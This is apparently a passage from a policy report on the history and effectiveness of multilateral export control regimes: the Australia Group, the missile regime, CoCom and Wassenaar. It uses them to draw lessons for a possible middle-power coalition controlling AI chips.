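All the members meet once a year in a plenary, usually in Paris, and decide by consensus. Smaller groups do much of the detailed work. Licensing and policy officials agree on changes to the control lists, usually without the plenary's approval. Technical experts review new technologies, while customs officers, prosecutors and intelligence officers compare cases. Members usually hold one more meeting between plenaries. They can also change a list by a silence procedure, under which a proposal passes if nobody objects by a set date.

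The group's five lists cover chemical precursors, equipment for making chemicals, equipment for biological work, human and animal pathogens and toxins, and plant pathogens. The equipment lists are the closest parallel to a list of chipmaking tools. They include reactors, pumps, valves and fermenters (Arms Control Association, *The Australia Group at a Glance*, 2021). Many ordinary factories use this equipment, so the lists have to specify which types need a licence.

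Brockmann finds that the Australia Group has been better than the other three regimes at agreeing on changes to its lists. Russia, which has blocked changes in those three, is not a member. Even so, Brockmann counts no major reform of the group in the decade before 2025, although some observers had expected more from governments with such similar views.

The Australia Group, which then had 33 member countries, made the most important change to its rules at its plenary in June 2002, nine months after the attacks of 11 September. In *New measures to fight the spread of Chemical and Biological Weapons*, the group announced tougher controls that also covered sales to terrorist groups. Its new guidelines included the no-undercut rule, and the group became the first of the four regimes to require catch-all controls. The guidelines also covered knowledge sent by phone, fax or email. For example,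 according to the Arms Control Association, a company might need permission to fax a recipe for growing microorganisms to another country.

### Compliance

The most detailed public evidence on whether members follow the rules is old. *Nonproliferation* (2002), a report by GAO, the US Congress's audit office, reported that the United States had failed to tell the Australia Group about 27 licences it had denied since 1996. The intended destinations included China, India and Syria, and fifteen of the licences were for chemicals that could serve as precursors.

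The State Department argued that it didn't have to report these denials because the government had made them for reasons unrelated to chemical or biological weapons. The secretariat in Canberra disagreed, saying members should report every refusal to export a listed item, whatever the reason, but Australia couldn't enforce that view. The American auditors made the formal recommendation that the State Department report all its denials. This is a weak result on the test of influence, even though conditions were favourable: the superpower was a founding member, and complying would have been a small burden.

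Other governments may have reported even less. In each of the four regimes, between 45% and 65% of members had never reported a denial, and three countries accounted for 66% of the 951 notifications across all four. Some members may have received few applications. Australia, France and Japan also informally discouraged companies from applying when a refusal was likely. This may stop the sale, but it leaves no denial to report, so the other members get no warning about the buyer.

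GAO found that members could not easily check whether others followed the no-undercut rule either, because they did not tell one another which exports they had approved. A State Department official said that the regimes relied on trust and were "self-policing". If one government approved a sale that another had refused, the other members might not have noticed for years. In a repeated game, that delay makes undercutting more tempting.

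Reporting was also slow. In 2002 the Australia Group distributed denial notifications on paper once a week, and State Department staff took six months to find the ones the auditors requested. The chair of one regime told the auditors that a delay of even a month would give a buyer ample time to find another supplier.

Catch-all controls varied between countries. Some governments had to show that an exporter knew for certain about a weapons programme, while the United States had to show only that the exporter knew or suspected. *Detecting, Investigating and Prosecuting Export Control Violations* (Bauer and Bromley, 2019) shows how this kind of control can fail in a German case about valves for an Iranian nuclear reactor. Officials warned the head of a company by letter and telephone that such sales might need a licence. He replied that he had received no relevant inquiries, although he had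 already signed supply contracts. The valves went to Iran, and a court later gave him a suspended prison sentence.

Members may have become more diligent since 2002, but outsiders cannot easily tell because licensing decisions and denial notifications remain confidential. The easiest improvement for an AI group would be to have members report approvals as well as refusals. When the United States proposed this to the Nuclear Suppliers Group in 2002, members worried about revealing companies' commercial information.

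### What four buyers obtained

#### Iraq

The new group did not stop Iraq's chemical weapons programme, which had prompted governments to create the group. Iraq went on using the weapons until its war with Iran ended in 1988, and in March of that year its forces killed thousands of people in the Kurdish town of Halabja. Lee cites a CIA estimate that Iran suffered more than 50,000 casualties from Iraqi chemical weapons.

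The Netherlands had attended the Brussels meeting, but a Dutch trader, Frans van Anraat, supplied Iraq with more than a thousand tonnes of thiodiglycol and continued until 1988. A Dutch court convicted him of complicity in war crimes in 2005, long after the war had ended.

Controls probably made Iraq's purchases slower and more expensive. By the late 1980s Iraq was building plants to produce its own precursors, as one would expect of a buyer that no longer trusted its foreign suppliers. This would count as a delay under the test of denial, but the plants also gave Iraq an industry that export controls could not restrict as easily.

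#### Libya

In the late 1980s the public learned that western companies had helped Libya build a chemical weapons plant at Rabta, south of Tripoli. A German company, Imhausen-Chemie, had played the central role, using front companies and documents for a supposed pharmaceutical project in Hong Kong. West Germany had been a member of the Australia Group from the start, but the group had concentrated on chemicals, while Imhausen was selling designs, equipment and expertise.

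Imhausen's director received a five-year prison sentence in 1990, and the scandal led Germany to rewrite its export law over the next few years. The changes increased penalties, made it a crime for Germans to help develop chemical weapons abroad, and required licences for certain unlisted goods that might go into weapons programmes. Companies also had to make a senior manager personally responsible for exports. Bauer and Bromley note that a German court can convict this manager simply for failing to prevent an illegal export.

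The group also widened its controls by adding a list of chemical manufacturing equipment. Under its guidelines, members should now also not let a buyer evade the lists by ordering a whole plant designed to make a chemical or biological agent. These changes came too late to keep Libya from producing mustard gas at Rabta. Libya declared more than 20 tonnes of it when it joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2004. Rabta is therefore better evidence that a supplier group can tighten its controls after a failure than that it can prevent one.

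#### Aum Shinrikyo

In March 1995 members of Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious movement, released the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo underground and killed more than a dozen people. The Australia Group's *Objectives of the Group* cites this attack alongside Iraq's. But the movement had bought its chemicals inside Japan, through companies it controlled, so the group's export rules did not apply, even though Japan was a founding member.

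The 2002 guidelines would not have closed this gap, because they also concern transfers to other countries. Japan needed domestic controls on who could buy and keep dangerous chemicals. An AI coalition would have the same difficulty with a developer that trained a dangerous model on chips already in the developer's own country.

#### Syria

Some of the material for Syria's programme left Europe before the group had effective controls. In 2014 the British government told Parliament that companies in Britain had exported several hundred tonnes of chemicals to Syria between 1983 and 1986, and that Syria had probably used them to make nerve agents.

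Britain did have controls in January 2012, when it licensed a company to sell sodium fluoride and potassium fluoride to Syria. Both chemicals are on the group's list because they can be used to make sarin. The stated purpose was to treat metal for window frames and shower cabinets. Syria's civil war was already under way and western governments suspected the Syrian government of having chemical weapons, but British officials did not see enough reason to refuse the licences. They revoked them that July after the EU tightened its sanctions, before the company had shipped anything under them.

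Because of the group's list, the company had to apply for a licence, and the licensing system gave the government a way to reverse its decision. The group did not improve the original decision, because each member judges the risk for itself. The EU's sanctions, which bound Britain, led the government to reverse it.

In the Belgian case, 168 tonnes of isopropanol reached Syria between 2014 and 2016, sent by three companies without the required licences. Isopropanol is a common solvent and an ingredient of sarin. It is not on the Australia Group's precursor list, but Belgian exporters needed a licence because of EU restrictions on trade with Syria.

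As Bauer and Bromley recount, the companies declared the goods under a code indicating that they needed no licence. Syrian Archive, an activist collective, later searched a UN trade database and found that Belgium was the only EU country to have reported exports of propanol or isopropanol to Syria since 2012. The two chemicals share a customs code, so the figures alone couldn't prove a violation. When the activists contacted Belgian customs, they learned that a criminal investigation had already begun.

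In February 2019 a court in Antwerp convicted the three companies and two of their directors. The chemical wholesaler's lawyer argued that the customs service's online tool had not mentioned the licence requirement, and that officials updated it only a day after the press reported the story. An internal audit found that customs staff had not carried out several required inspections. The court suspended most of the fines, leaving the companies to pay €200,000 between them. Belgian officials said they had no indication that anyone had used the isopropanol to make sarin.

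This failure occurred mostly at the port. Belgium had the relevant law and belonged to the Australia Group, but its inspectors did not check the shipments. An AI coalition would also depend on customs officers who could tell one chip from another, and it would have trouble controlling components that are too widely used to put on a list.

### Why the group's effect is hard to measure

Most of these cases are failures, but they are not a fair sample. A shipment that gets through may lead to a trial, an inspection or an attack, any of which can make the news, whereas a refusal stays confidential and the buyer has no reason to tell anyone. The public record therefore probably makes the group look less effective than it is.

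The group's *Background Paper* concedes that nobody can measure the effect of licensing in absolute terms, but argues that it has cut off some sources, forced some countries to use less efficient methods, and perhaps made others give up. GAO reported that nonproliferation experts held similar views, including that some countries had stopped trying to acquire chemical weapons. But it named none of these countries, and it cautioned that governments were using several other policies against proliferation at the same time.

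We also cannot tell from this case which features of the group have mattered most. The Australian chair, American membership, Russia's absence and a shared abhorrence of chemical weapons have all been constant, so there is no period without one of them for comparison. In an AI coalition of middle powers, the United States would be absent and the members might disagree about the danger. We can draw ideas from the Australia Group's history about how to run such a coalition, but not conclusions about whether it would survive under those conditions.

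### The Chemical Weapons Convention

For its first twelve years, the Australia Group tried to restrict ingredients for weapons that countries could still own under international law. The Geneva Protocol banned the use of chemical weapons but not their production or storage. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which entered into force in April 1997, banned all three. It also created the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), whose inspectors visit military sites and chemical plants. All but four UN member states have joined the treaty.

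Australia helped write the Chemical Weapons Convention. By Lee's account, the negotiations stalled in the 1980s over technical questions, including how to distinguish weapons chemicals from those with legitimate industrial uses. In 1989 Australia hosted a conference for representatives of 66 governments and the chemical industry. Mathews then joined a small Australian team in Geneva, where he drafted annexes on which chemicals to control and how to verify compliance. His work on the group's first lists had prepared him for this.

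This is the case's strongest evidence that a middle power can influence the superpowers. The treaty obliged the United States and Russia to destroy the world's largest chemical arsenals. But both had their own reasons to disarm, and had already agreed in 1990 to stop making chemical weapons and destroy most of their stocks. Australia helped turn that willingness into workable rules. It could not have done as much if either government had been determined to keep its weapons.

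The treaty forbids its parties to help anyone acquire chemical weapons, but lets each country decide how to regulate its exporters. The group gives its members common lists and a way to warn one another about buyers. The treaty's inspectors can then look for what the licensing officials missed. Syria joined the treaty in 2013 and declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemical weapons material. But in May 2026 the head of the OPCW reported the discovery of more munitions, chemicals and equipment that the former government had hidden. They were found only after that government had fallen and its successor had begun to cooperate.

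The Biological Weapons Convention bans biological weapons but has no verification system, so controlling them depends more on the Australia Group's export licensing. AI has no equivalent ban or inspectorate. A supplier group on AI would therefore have to decide for itself which uses were unacceptable, a question the two weapons treaties have largely settled for the Australia Group.

### Membership and the spread of the lists

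The group grew quickly while Europe was reuniting after the Cold War and has hardly grown since. The figures come from Brockmann.

| Period | States that joined | Total at the end |
|---|---|---|
| 1985 | 15 founders and two more the same year | 17 |
| 1986–1990 | Three European states | 20 |
| 1991–1996 | Five former Warsaw Pact members, three Nordic states, Argentina and South Korea | 30 |
| 2000–2001 | Cyprus, Turkey and Bulgaria | 33 |
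| 2002–2007 | Five states that completed the EU's membership, then Ukraine and Croatia | 40 |
| 2008–2026 | Mexico (2013) and India (2018) | 42 |

The European Union is also a full participant. To join, a country first submits an expression of interest, and the chair invites a formal application only if no member objects. This spares the applicant much of the paperwork if the members are not ready to consider it. The members then examine the applicant's laws and can question it directly before deciding by consensus.

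An applicant to the Australia Group must have joined the Biological and Chemical Weapons Conventions and must make, export or tranship items on the group's control lists. It also needs working export controls and penalties that it is willing to impose. Members also consider whether they are willing to share intelligence with the applicant, according to the Arms Control Association. A country with excellent laws may therefore still be turned away.

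Many more countries use the group's lists than belong to the group. Brockmann finds that most of the states that have recently introduced export controls use some version of the lists. Some copy them directly, and others adopt the EU's list, which combines the lists of all four export control regimes. Russia and China also control some of the listed items, though the Arms Control Association says neither controls all of them.

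Judged by adoption, this is a considerable success, but the group did not achieve it alone. In 2004 the UN Security Council passed Resolution 1540, which requires every country to have effective export controls. The group's lists were ready to use, and the EU, the United States and others ran training programmes for governments that needed help. Australia, a middle power, had organised the standard, but the United States, Russia and China helped create demand for it by letting the resolution pass when any of them could have vetoed it.

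Adherence has done much less to spread the lists. The group created adherent status in 2014, and for ten years only Kazakhstan used it. Adherents get briefings, regular contact with the chair and help with their laws, but the group's website describes these benefits only vaguely. Members have also ruled out any automatic path from adherence to membership. A coalition on AI could offer better benefits, such as early access to test results or quicker licences.

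### The complaint that the group is a cartel

Governments outside the group have objected to it since before the Chemical Weapons Convention existed. They see it as a small club of mostly rich countries that meets in private, chooses its own members and makes rules that affect everyone else's trade. In the 1990s and 2000s, many developing countries came to regard its work as incompatible with disarmament, according to a 2024 post by the disarmament expert Jean Pascal Zanders on the blog The Trench.

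Their legal argument rests on Article XI of the treaty, which protects members' right to trade in chemicals for peaceful purposes. Countries in the Non-Aligned Movement argued that a state that had given up chemical weapons and accepted inspectors should not face extra barriers from a private group. They made a similar argument about the Biological Weapons Convention. Some also complain that refusing a country membership in the group implies that it wants such weapons.

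Members reply that the treaty also forbids them to help anyone make chemical weapons, and that they cannot meet this obligation without licensing exports. In 1992, while the treaty was still being negotiated, Australia announced for the group that members would review their controls, aiming to remove them for parties to the treaty that fully complied with it. The members have kept the group and its lists. That is understandable, since Syria joined the treaty and hid part of its programme, but critics can fairly say that the 1992 promise helped to win their support for the treaty.

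The other reply, made on the Australia Group's website, is that licensing has a minimal effect on total trade in the items the group covers. In 2002 the group's members argued that licensing helps legitimate trade to grow, because companies need not fear that they are supplying a weapons programme. The Acronym Institute, a British disarmament organisation, published the text. Outsiders cannot check these claims against the licence refusals, which are confidential, but economists have looked for effects in the trade figures.

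China took the dispute to the UN General Assembly, which adopted China's resolutions on "peaceful uses" of technology in 2021, 2022 and 2024. Many governments saw the resolutions as criticism of all four regimes. Brockmann suggests they won support partly because they appealed to countries with other grievances, including sanctions and particular licence refusals.

No member of the Australia Group voted for any of the three resolutions, though India abstained each time and Argentina abstained twice before voting against the third. Kazakhstan, then the group's only adherent, voted for all three. Its government apparently saw no contradiction between using the group's lists and supporting complaints about how such groups work. A government can therefore adopt a coalition's standards without supporting the coalition politically.

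The group has responded mainly by being more open. It publishes its lists, guidelines and criteria for adding items, and briefs about 50 outside governments a year. In a joint statement for its anniversary, the Australia Group (2025) described its work as a benefit to the whole world. Brockmann recommends publishing more practical guidance and recruiting adherents from more regions. These steps would help governments that want to use the rules, but outsiders would still have no vote on the lists, which is a large part of the complaint.

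An AI coalition would probably face stronger objections. Nobody has a legitimate need for nerve gas, but hospitals, schools and businesses everywhere want AI. Governments that lacked chips and models would easily suspect the coalition's members of protecting their own industries.

### The group in 2025 and 2026

The pace of adherence increased in 2025, the group's fortieth year. Albania declared its adherence on 20 May, and Montenegro followed later in the year. Neither is a major supplier of chemicals. Both are candidates for EU membership, so they had other reasons to bring their export laws into line. Singapore, a much more important trading centre, took part in an outreach session at the July 2025 plenary in Sydney but did not become an adherent.

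At that meeting the Australia Group (2025) added new items to its lists and expressed alarm about chloropicrin, a choking agent that also has civilian uses. Ukraine, a member of the group, accuses Russia of using it on the battlefield. Members urged all countries to strictly control exports of the chemical. Such controls could limit Russia's foreign purchases but would have little effect on what Russia's own chemical industry can make.

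At its next plenary, held in Paris from 8 to 12 June 2026, the Australia Group updated its lists again and discussed weapons programmes in Russia, Iran and North Korea. The chair's statement also mentioned Russia's alleged role in poisoning the opposition leader Alexei Navalny. Russia could have blocked this language if it had been a member and the text had required consensus. The statement is formally the chair's own, so the group can always publish one, though Brockmann notes that in practice members have always agreed on the text.

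Some members are also taking on more of the outreach. Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2026) reports that its officials told the Paris meeting about their work with governments in Asia, including the Philippines. The members agreed to do more outreach, individually and together. That could make the group less dependent on Australia, and perhaps on the United States, whose commitment Brockmann considers uncertain. He sees signs that Washington is losing interest in broad controls that apply to every country and prefers to act against chosen targets, alone or with a few partners.

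## The missile regime and the Wassenaar Arrangement as case histories

The United States joined the Australia Group after another country proposed it, but it led the effort to control missile exports. Karp's *Stemming the Spread of Missiles*, a 2012 review for the missile regime's 25th anniversary, traces that effort to the late 1970s, when press and intelligence reports showed more than two dozen countries pursuing long-range rocketry. Many relied on Soviet Scud missiles, while Iraq, Libya and others were buying technology in Europe. The Reagan administration distrusted new treaties but wanted other suppliers to act with it. It negotiated in secret with the rest of the Group of Seven (G7): Britain, Canada, France, Italy, Japan and West Germany. The seven announced the Missile Technology Control Regime on 16 April 1987.

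### The threshold and the sanctions behind it

The missile regime's threshold is a payload of 500 kilograms carried 300 kilometres. Richard Speier, one of the American negotiators, explained that they chose 500 kilograms because a fairly simple nuclear weapon weighs about that much, and 300 kilometres because that is the distance that matters in the smallest regions where a country might use one (Spector 2018, *The Missile Technology Control Regime and Shifting Proliferation Challenges*).

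The negotiators also considered what they could still stop. About a dozen countries already had Scuds, and Karp writes that the rules avoided a confrontation over them. Scud technology later became the regime's hardest problem. An AI coalition might make a similar compromise by setting its threshold for chips just above what most buyers already own. Governments would agree to that more easily, but buyers could keep building with the older chips.

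The control list has two categories. Category I contains complete missiles and drones above the threshold, along with their major components. Members apply a strong presumption of denial to these items, and they do not license exports of the factories that make them. Category II contains materials, equipment and technology that could help a country build such a missile but mostly have other uses. Members decide on exports of these items case by case.

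After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors learned that Iraq had designed chemical and biological warheads, which can weigh much less than nuclear ones. The missile regime's members responded in 1992 and 1993 by keeping the technical threshold but extending the presumption of denial to missiles of any size that they judged a buyer meant for weapons of mass destruction.

The regime cannot punish anyone, but the United States can impose sanctions under its Arms Export Control Act on foreign companies that trade in missile technology. Israel and some other countries pledged to Washington to follow the regime's guidelines, which exempts them from those sanctions. Since 2003 the United States has repeatedly sanctioned Chinese companies for helping the Iranian and North Korean missile programmes.

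### Condor II, Brazil and South Africa

Spector and Karp think the regime has greatly reduced the spread of missiles. The security scholar Waheguru Pal Singh Sidhu is much more sceptical in *Looking Back*, his 2007 review for the Arms Control Association. The three largely discuss the same countries but disagree about why those countries gave up their missiles.

Argentina, Egypt and Iraq jointly developed the Condor II ballistic missile until 1990. Spector counts its end as a success for diplomacy based on the regime's standards. Sidhu finds a different explanation for each partner. In Argentina, political change at home and better relations with its neighbours mattered at least as much as the technology embargo. Egypt received about $2 billion a year in American aid and had made peace with Israel. Iraq left to pursue its own missile programme, and dismantling that programme took a war and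 years of UN inspections. The embargo probably made the joint project harder to finish, but only Argentina and Egypt gave up the ambition behind it, and both had other reasons to.

Brazil ended two missile programmes in the early 1990s and joined the regime in 1995, after gaining access to American technical help for its space launch programme. Karp argues that the regime grew through such deals because each new member had its own needs. Sidhu notes the argument that countries like Brazil joined to get space technology. In both accounts, the United States played the main part because it had the technology Brazil wanted.

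South Africa abandoned its ballistic missile and a closely linked space rocket in 1994. The missile had lost most of its purpose because South Africa had already given up its nuclear weapons and apartheid was ending. Domestic politics can explain why it gave up the missile, but not why it also gave up the rocket, which had a civilian use. The United States had made giving up the rocket a condition of supporting South Africa's membership in the missile regime, so American pressure and the attraction of joining seem to have changed the outcome in this case.

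Spector accepts that outside events helped in nearly all the successes, but argues that the regime gave diplomats a standard to invoke when a new government or the end of a conflict created an opening. Sidhu's evidence is compatible with this modest claim. Alberque and Wright (2021), in *Revitalizing the Missile Technology Control Regime*, similarly conclude that the regime can delay a programme and make it more expensive, but that members need separate rewards or punishments to prevent one.

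Karp counts roughly a dozen countries that were considering intercontinental missiles in the late 1980s, and only Iran, North Korea, India and possibly Pakistan by 2012. But he also says that wars between states had become rarer, which made large missile forces harder to justify. We therefore can't tell from the count alone how much of the decline was due to the missile regime.

Taiwan and South Korea dropped ballistic missile programmes but then developed advanced cruise missiles, which fly like small aircraft. Alberque and Wright count three countries with cruise missiles in 1987 and 23 in 2021. A coalition that controlled only the most powerful AI chips might similarly lead developers to use large numbers of weaker ones instead.

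### Pakistan, Iran and North Korea

The sources disagree even about whether one of the successes happened. Spector lists China's 1992 decision not to transfer M-11 and M-9 missiles to Pakistan as a success. But according to Karp, China supplied M-11s to Pakistan in 1992 and 1993, and Sidhu reports shipments of both types. China was never a member, although it promised to stop missile exports in 1992, 1994, 1998 and 2000. Pakistan also bought missiles from North Korea.

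Iran's case leaves open how long denial can work. Leaked American cables alleged that Chinese-made graphite vanes, which steer a rocket's exhaust, were still reaching Iran through North Korea in 2010. Karp takes this as a sign that Iran depended on imports. The missile expert Uzi Rubin, whom he cites, thinks that Iran's industry had already passed the point where export controls could stop it and that imports only sped up its progress. If Rubin is right, tighter licensing would have helped most in the 1980s and 1990s, before Iran had learned to make the parts.

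For many years, North Korea seemed to have developed its missiles mainly by itself from Scuds it obtained through Egypt around 1980. In October 2010 it displayed the Musudan, apparently based on a Soviet submarine missile, and a later analysis found that it had also relied on Russian supplies for its other rockets. Russia had been a member of the missile regime since 1995. Karp concludes that Russia's compliance looked doubtful, or that its law enforcement was very poor.

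Western members had failures of their own. In 2002 Iraq gave the UN Security Council a dossier on its weapons programmes that named nine American companies, seven British and one French among its suppliers of missile technology. Some of these sales may have predated the regime's founding in 1987, so the dossier is better evidence of who supplied Iraq than of how often members broke the rules.

Sidhu also argues that the regime encouraged some of the programmes it was meant to stop. India officially justified part of its missile work as a way to become less vulnerable to technology embargoes, and Israel, India, Pakistan and North Korea all tested new missiles in the six years after the regime began. The Indian statement is good evidence for his view, but the tests are weaker evidence because a missile that flew in 1987 or 1988 must have been in development before the regime was announced.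 Still, a country that learns to make its own missiles can then sell them, as North Korea did.

The regime has done better when judged by whether others adopt its rules. The Security Council used the regime's list to define which missile items countries may not send to Iran or North Korea, and applied stricter rules than the regime's own. Countries that never joined, such as Cyprus and Iraq, adopted the guidelines and list to meet their obligations under Resolution 1540.

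### Missile defence and drones

In 1999 several European members, notably the Netherlands, proposed going beyond export controls with a code of conduct on ballistic missiles that would be open to every country. Governments adopted it at The Hague in November 2002, and 93 signed at once. Signatories promise restraint in developing missiles, declare their policies each year and give notice of test launches.

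By 2012, 134 countries had signed, an impressive result for a middle-power proposal, but it had less effect on the countries with the most missiles. China, India, Iran, North Korea, Pakistan and Syria stayed out at first. The United States signed, but it had already left the treaty limiting missile defences in June 2002. Sidhu writes that this withdrawal ended European hopes of at least slowing the American missile defence programme.

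Other members also had little influence over American policy on drones. The regime's guidelines presume against exporting large military drones, even for surveillance, because they can carry 500 kilograms for more than 300 kilometres. China, which is outside the regime, could sell armed drones to countries that the United States turned away. The United States proposed relaxing the rule for drones that fly slower than 800 kilometres an hour. The members did not reach consensus, and in 2020 the United States made the change in its own policy.

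The United States has since loosened its export policy further. In January 2025 the Biden administration told officials to consider some exports of missiles, drones and space rockets to trusted partners case by case. That September the Trump administration announced that it would judge exports of large drones much as it judges exports of crewed military aircraft. The regime's text did not change. Other members could refuse to amend it, but each government interprets the guidelines for itself, and no country was in a position to sanction the United States as the United States sanctions others.

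### From CoCom to Wassenaar

The Cold War committee CoCom gave its members much more control over one another's exports. A member that wanted to sell certain highly sensitive goods to a communist country needed every other member's consent. According to Casey, the United States' partners noticed that it asked for the most exceptions and also used its veto the most.

Britain and France did much of the early work on CoCom's export controls. In 1949 they drew up a list of goods and negotiated over it with other European governments, partly because they were alarmed by Soviet progress towards an atomic bomb. American officials wanted Britain and France to lead, believing that other Europeans would accept controls more readily from them. CoCom never published its lists, which protected governments from criticism at home and retaliation from Moscow. By the mid-1950s the European members, who traded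 more with the Soviet bloc than the United States did, had persuaded CoCom to drop many of the controls.

After the Soviet Union collapsed, many American allies saw CoCom as an obstacle to bringing Russia into the world economy. CoCom closed on 31 March 1994. The Wassenaar Arrangement, which followed in 1996, admitted Russia and several other former communist countries and named no target countries. Since 2013 its lists have included software for breaking into computers.

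Each member of Wassenaar decides for itself whether to license an export. A member may sell something that another has refused to sell, as long as it notifies the others. In 2001 a US Senate committee called Wassenaar "the least effective" of the regimes, partly for this reason.

Wassenaar members still need consensus to change the control lists, so one objection can block a new control. Sales of the item then remain legal unless a national government forbids them. A veto had the opposite effect in CoCom, where one objection could stop a sale.

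### Consensus with Russia inside

Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 made this weakness matter much more. Wassenaar has no procedure for expelling a member. *Rethinking the Wassenaar Minus One Strategy*, an analysis from the Washington research institute CSIS, points out that expulsion would need the agreement of all 42 members, including Russia.

Members submitted 105 proposals in the 2022 review of the lists. They agreed on several changes, including updates on high-performance computers and lasers and a new entry for supersonic flight technology, but did not agree on quantum computers or industrial 3D printing. SIPRI finds that several major proposals have failed since then. The European Commission (2025) attributes the small number of changes across the regimes in 2024 to Russia's behaviour.

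Russia was only one cause of delay. In the 2022 review *The multilateral export control regimes*, Brockmann expected the proposals on quantum technology and additive manufacturing to need more time whatever happened in Ukraine, because new technologies are hard to define for a control list. CSIS estimates that adding a technology can take up to three years.

Wassenaar has kept working on less contentious items. At the end of 2025 the chair reported updates on lasers, cameras, seabed surveying equipment and parachutes. Members also removed some temperature sensors and underwater lights that no longer had military significance. These changes help licensing officials, but they did not include the technologies that governments most wanted to add.

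American support has also weakened, although the United States had done the most to promote new controls on technology. According to SIPRI, in March 2025 the US Commerce Department reportedly restricted staff travel to Wassenaar meetings, where officials discussed such controls, and sharply reduced working-level contact with foreign governments.

### National lists outside the regime

Wassenaar members may control more than the common lists require. Governments that supported the blocked proposals could therefore put them into national law. They had already discussed the technical details with one another, so they could write similar entries without a new organisation.

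The table shows the main steps. The dates for 2024 come from CSIS. The tax news site VATupdate describes the Dutch and Spanish lists of 2023. The law firm Pillsbury's *New EU and UK Export Controls on Emerging Technologies* covers the EU measure, and the Japanese company Timewell describes the British measure that followed.

| Date | Government | Main subjects |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Netherlands and Spain | Between them, some chipmaking equipment, quantum computers and related electronics |
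| 2 February 2024 | France | Quantum computing, advanced semiconductors |
| 11 March 2024 | Britain | Quantum computing, semiconductors, additive manufacturing |
| 19 June 2024 | Canada | Quantum computing, advanced semiconductors |
| 1 July 2024 | Italy | Quantum technology, semiconductors |
| 6 September 2024 | United States | Quantum computing, chipmaking equipment, technology for the newest transistors, additive manufacturing |
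| 7 September 2024 | Netherlands | More types of chipmaking equipment |
| 8 September 2024 | Japan | Quantum computing, semiconductors, scanning electron microscopes |
| 3 October 2024 | Norway | "Critical goods and technologies" |
| 15 November 2025 | European Union | Quantum technology, chipmaking equipment, advanced computing, additive manufacturing, high-temperature materials and coatings, some biotechnology tools |
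| 16 December 2025 | Britain | Entries renumbered to match the EU's |

The American rule of September 2024 also rewarded countries that adopted equivalent controls, by letting companies export listed items to them without an individual licence. Eleven countries, nine in Europe plus Japan and Australia, qualified for at least some of the 24 technologies.

The lists did not match completely. In CSIS's summary, the British and American measures covered additive manufacturing, but the French and Canadian ones did not. Because the licence exception depended on each country's own controls, the eleven countries qualified for different technologies. South Korea, a leading maker of memory chips, was not among them. CSIS's timeline does not include India, Turkey, Mexico or South Africa, all members of Wassenaar.

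Differences between national lists were a particular problem inside the EU, because a company could move a machine freely from a country that controlled it to one that did not, and export it from there. Valdis Dombrovskis, then a vice-president of the European Commission, used this example to argue for a single list. EU law partly addressed the problem by allowing a member state to require a licence for an item on another member's published list. The EU presentation *EU Export Controls regulatory updates* describes a procedure for coordinating new national lists, which the Commission recommended in April 2025.

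A single EU list posed a legal difficulty. Mondaq's *EU updates dual-use export control list* explains that Article 17(1) of the EU's dual-use regulation lets the Commission amend the common list in line with commitments that member states have accepted in the regimes. But Russia was preventing Wassenaar from agreeing on any. On 23 May 2025 the member states told the Commission that they had all accepted further commitments, "also as members of the Wassenaar Arrangement", which gave the Commission a basis for acting on proposals that Wassenaar had not adopted.

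The Commission adopted the new list on 8 September 2025. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, had two months to object, according to the University of Liège's *Publication of the updated Annex I to Regulation 2021/821 for 2025*. Neither objected. Holland High Tech's *EU takes over export control of dual-use technologies to bypass Russian blockade* cites a *Financial Times* report that the Commission had not acted without international consensus in this way since the invasion of Ukraine. The regulation also applies in Cyprus, the only EU country that does not belong to Wassenaar.

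National controls remained after the common list took effect, though governments had to remove or amend entries that overlapped with it. The Netherlands published its changes on 24 November 2025 and applied them retroactively from 15 November, according to Hogan Lovells' *EU updates dual-use control list*. The European Commission's *Information Note* (2026) still lists measures that individual member states have adopted under the regulation, so exporters have to check more than one set of rules.

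The controls on quantum technology are a substantial success in terms of adoption. Governments got around a veto without expelling Russia or leaving Wassenaar. An analysis by the International Institute for Strategic Studies, summarised in The Quantum Insider's *Western Quantum Export Controls Are Evolving Into an Industrial Strategy*, describes the controls as largely harmonised but legally separate.

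It is less clear how much the United States led. It belongs to Wassenaar and rewarded countries that matched its controls. But France, Britain, Canada and Italy acted before the American rule of September 2024, and the EU completed its list after the United States had reduced its engagement. These measures are good evidence that middle powers can extend common controls without waiting for the United States, but they do not show that middle powers could do so against American wishes, because the United States adopted much the same controls itself.

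Confidentiality again makes it hard to tell whether the lists deny anyone the technology, and governments with similar lists may still decide differently on whether to approve a sale. EU governments must consult one another before approving a sale that another has refused, but that duty does not cover Britain, Canada or Japan. *Multilateral export controls*, from Spain's Elcano Royal Institute, notes that like-minded suppliers have no formal way to coordinate outside the four regimes, though they often talk informally around regime meetings. It proposes a permanent arrangement for sharing information and updating lists.

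European governments worry that a new group would explicitly target China and provoke retaliation. SIPRI warns that countries using controls outside the regimes for strategic advantage will weaken the claim that export controls serve a common security purpose. It also notes that proposals for alternative groups have gained little support.

### Leadership, enforcement and speed

Australia's permanent chairmanship looks most valuable when compared with the missile regime's annual chair, which Russia held when it invaded Ukraine in 2022. Most members stopped working with Russia on outreach, but the Russian chair still made an official visit to Belarus on 2 and 3 March, a week after the invasion began. That October, the members could not agree on a public statement.

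But a permanent Australian chair would not have removed Russia's veto in Wassenaar. The Australia Group avoids that veto only because Russia is not a member. An AI coalition would gain more from choosing its first members carefully than from choosing the right chair, though being selective would reduce its coverage.

The missile regime was backed by American sanctions, which could hurt a foreign company that had broken no law in its own country. Neither Australia nor Wassenaar's secretariat could supply that kind of enforcement. The EU's list is binding in 27 countries, and their courts can punish exporters who ignore it, so it is stronger than a supplier regime's political promise. But it does not reach a Chinese or American company selling from its own territory. To affect such a company, the EU would have to use other leverage, such as access to its market.

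The United States led the fastest coordination of export controls in recent years. In early 2022 it required licences for a wide range of technology going to Russia and Belarus, and applied its foreign direct product rule to foreign-made goods. It exempted countries that promised similar controls, and 37 soon did. Many were also alarmed by the invasion of Ukraine, so the rule was not their only motive. In 2025, after American policy changed, Western arms embargoes on Russia became less coordinated, according to SIPRI (2026).

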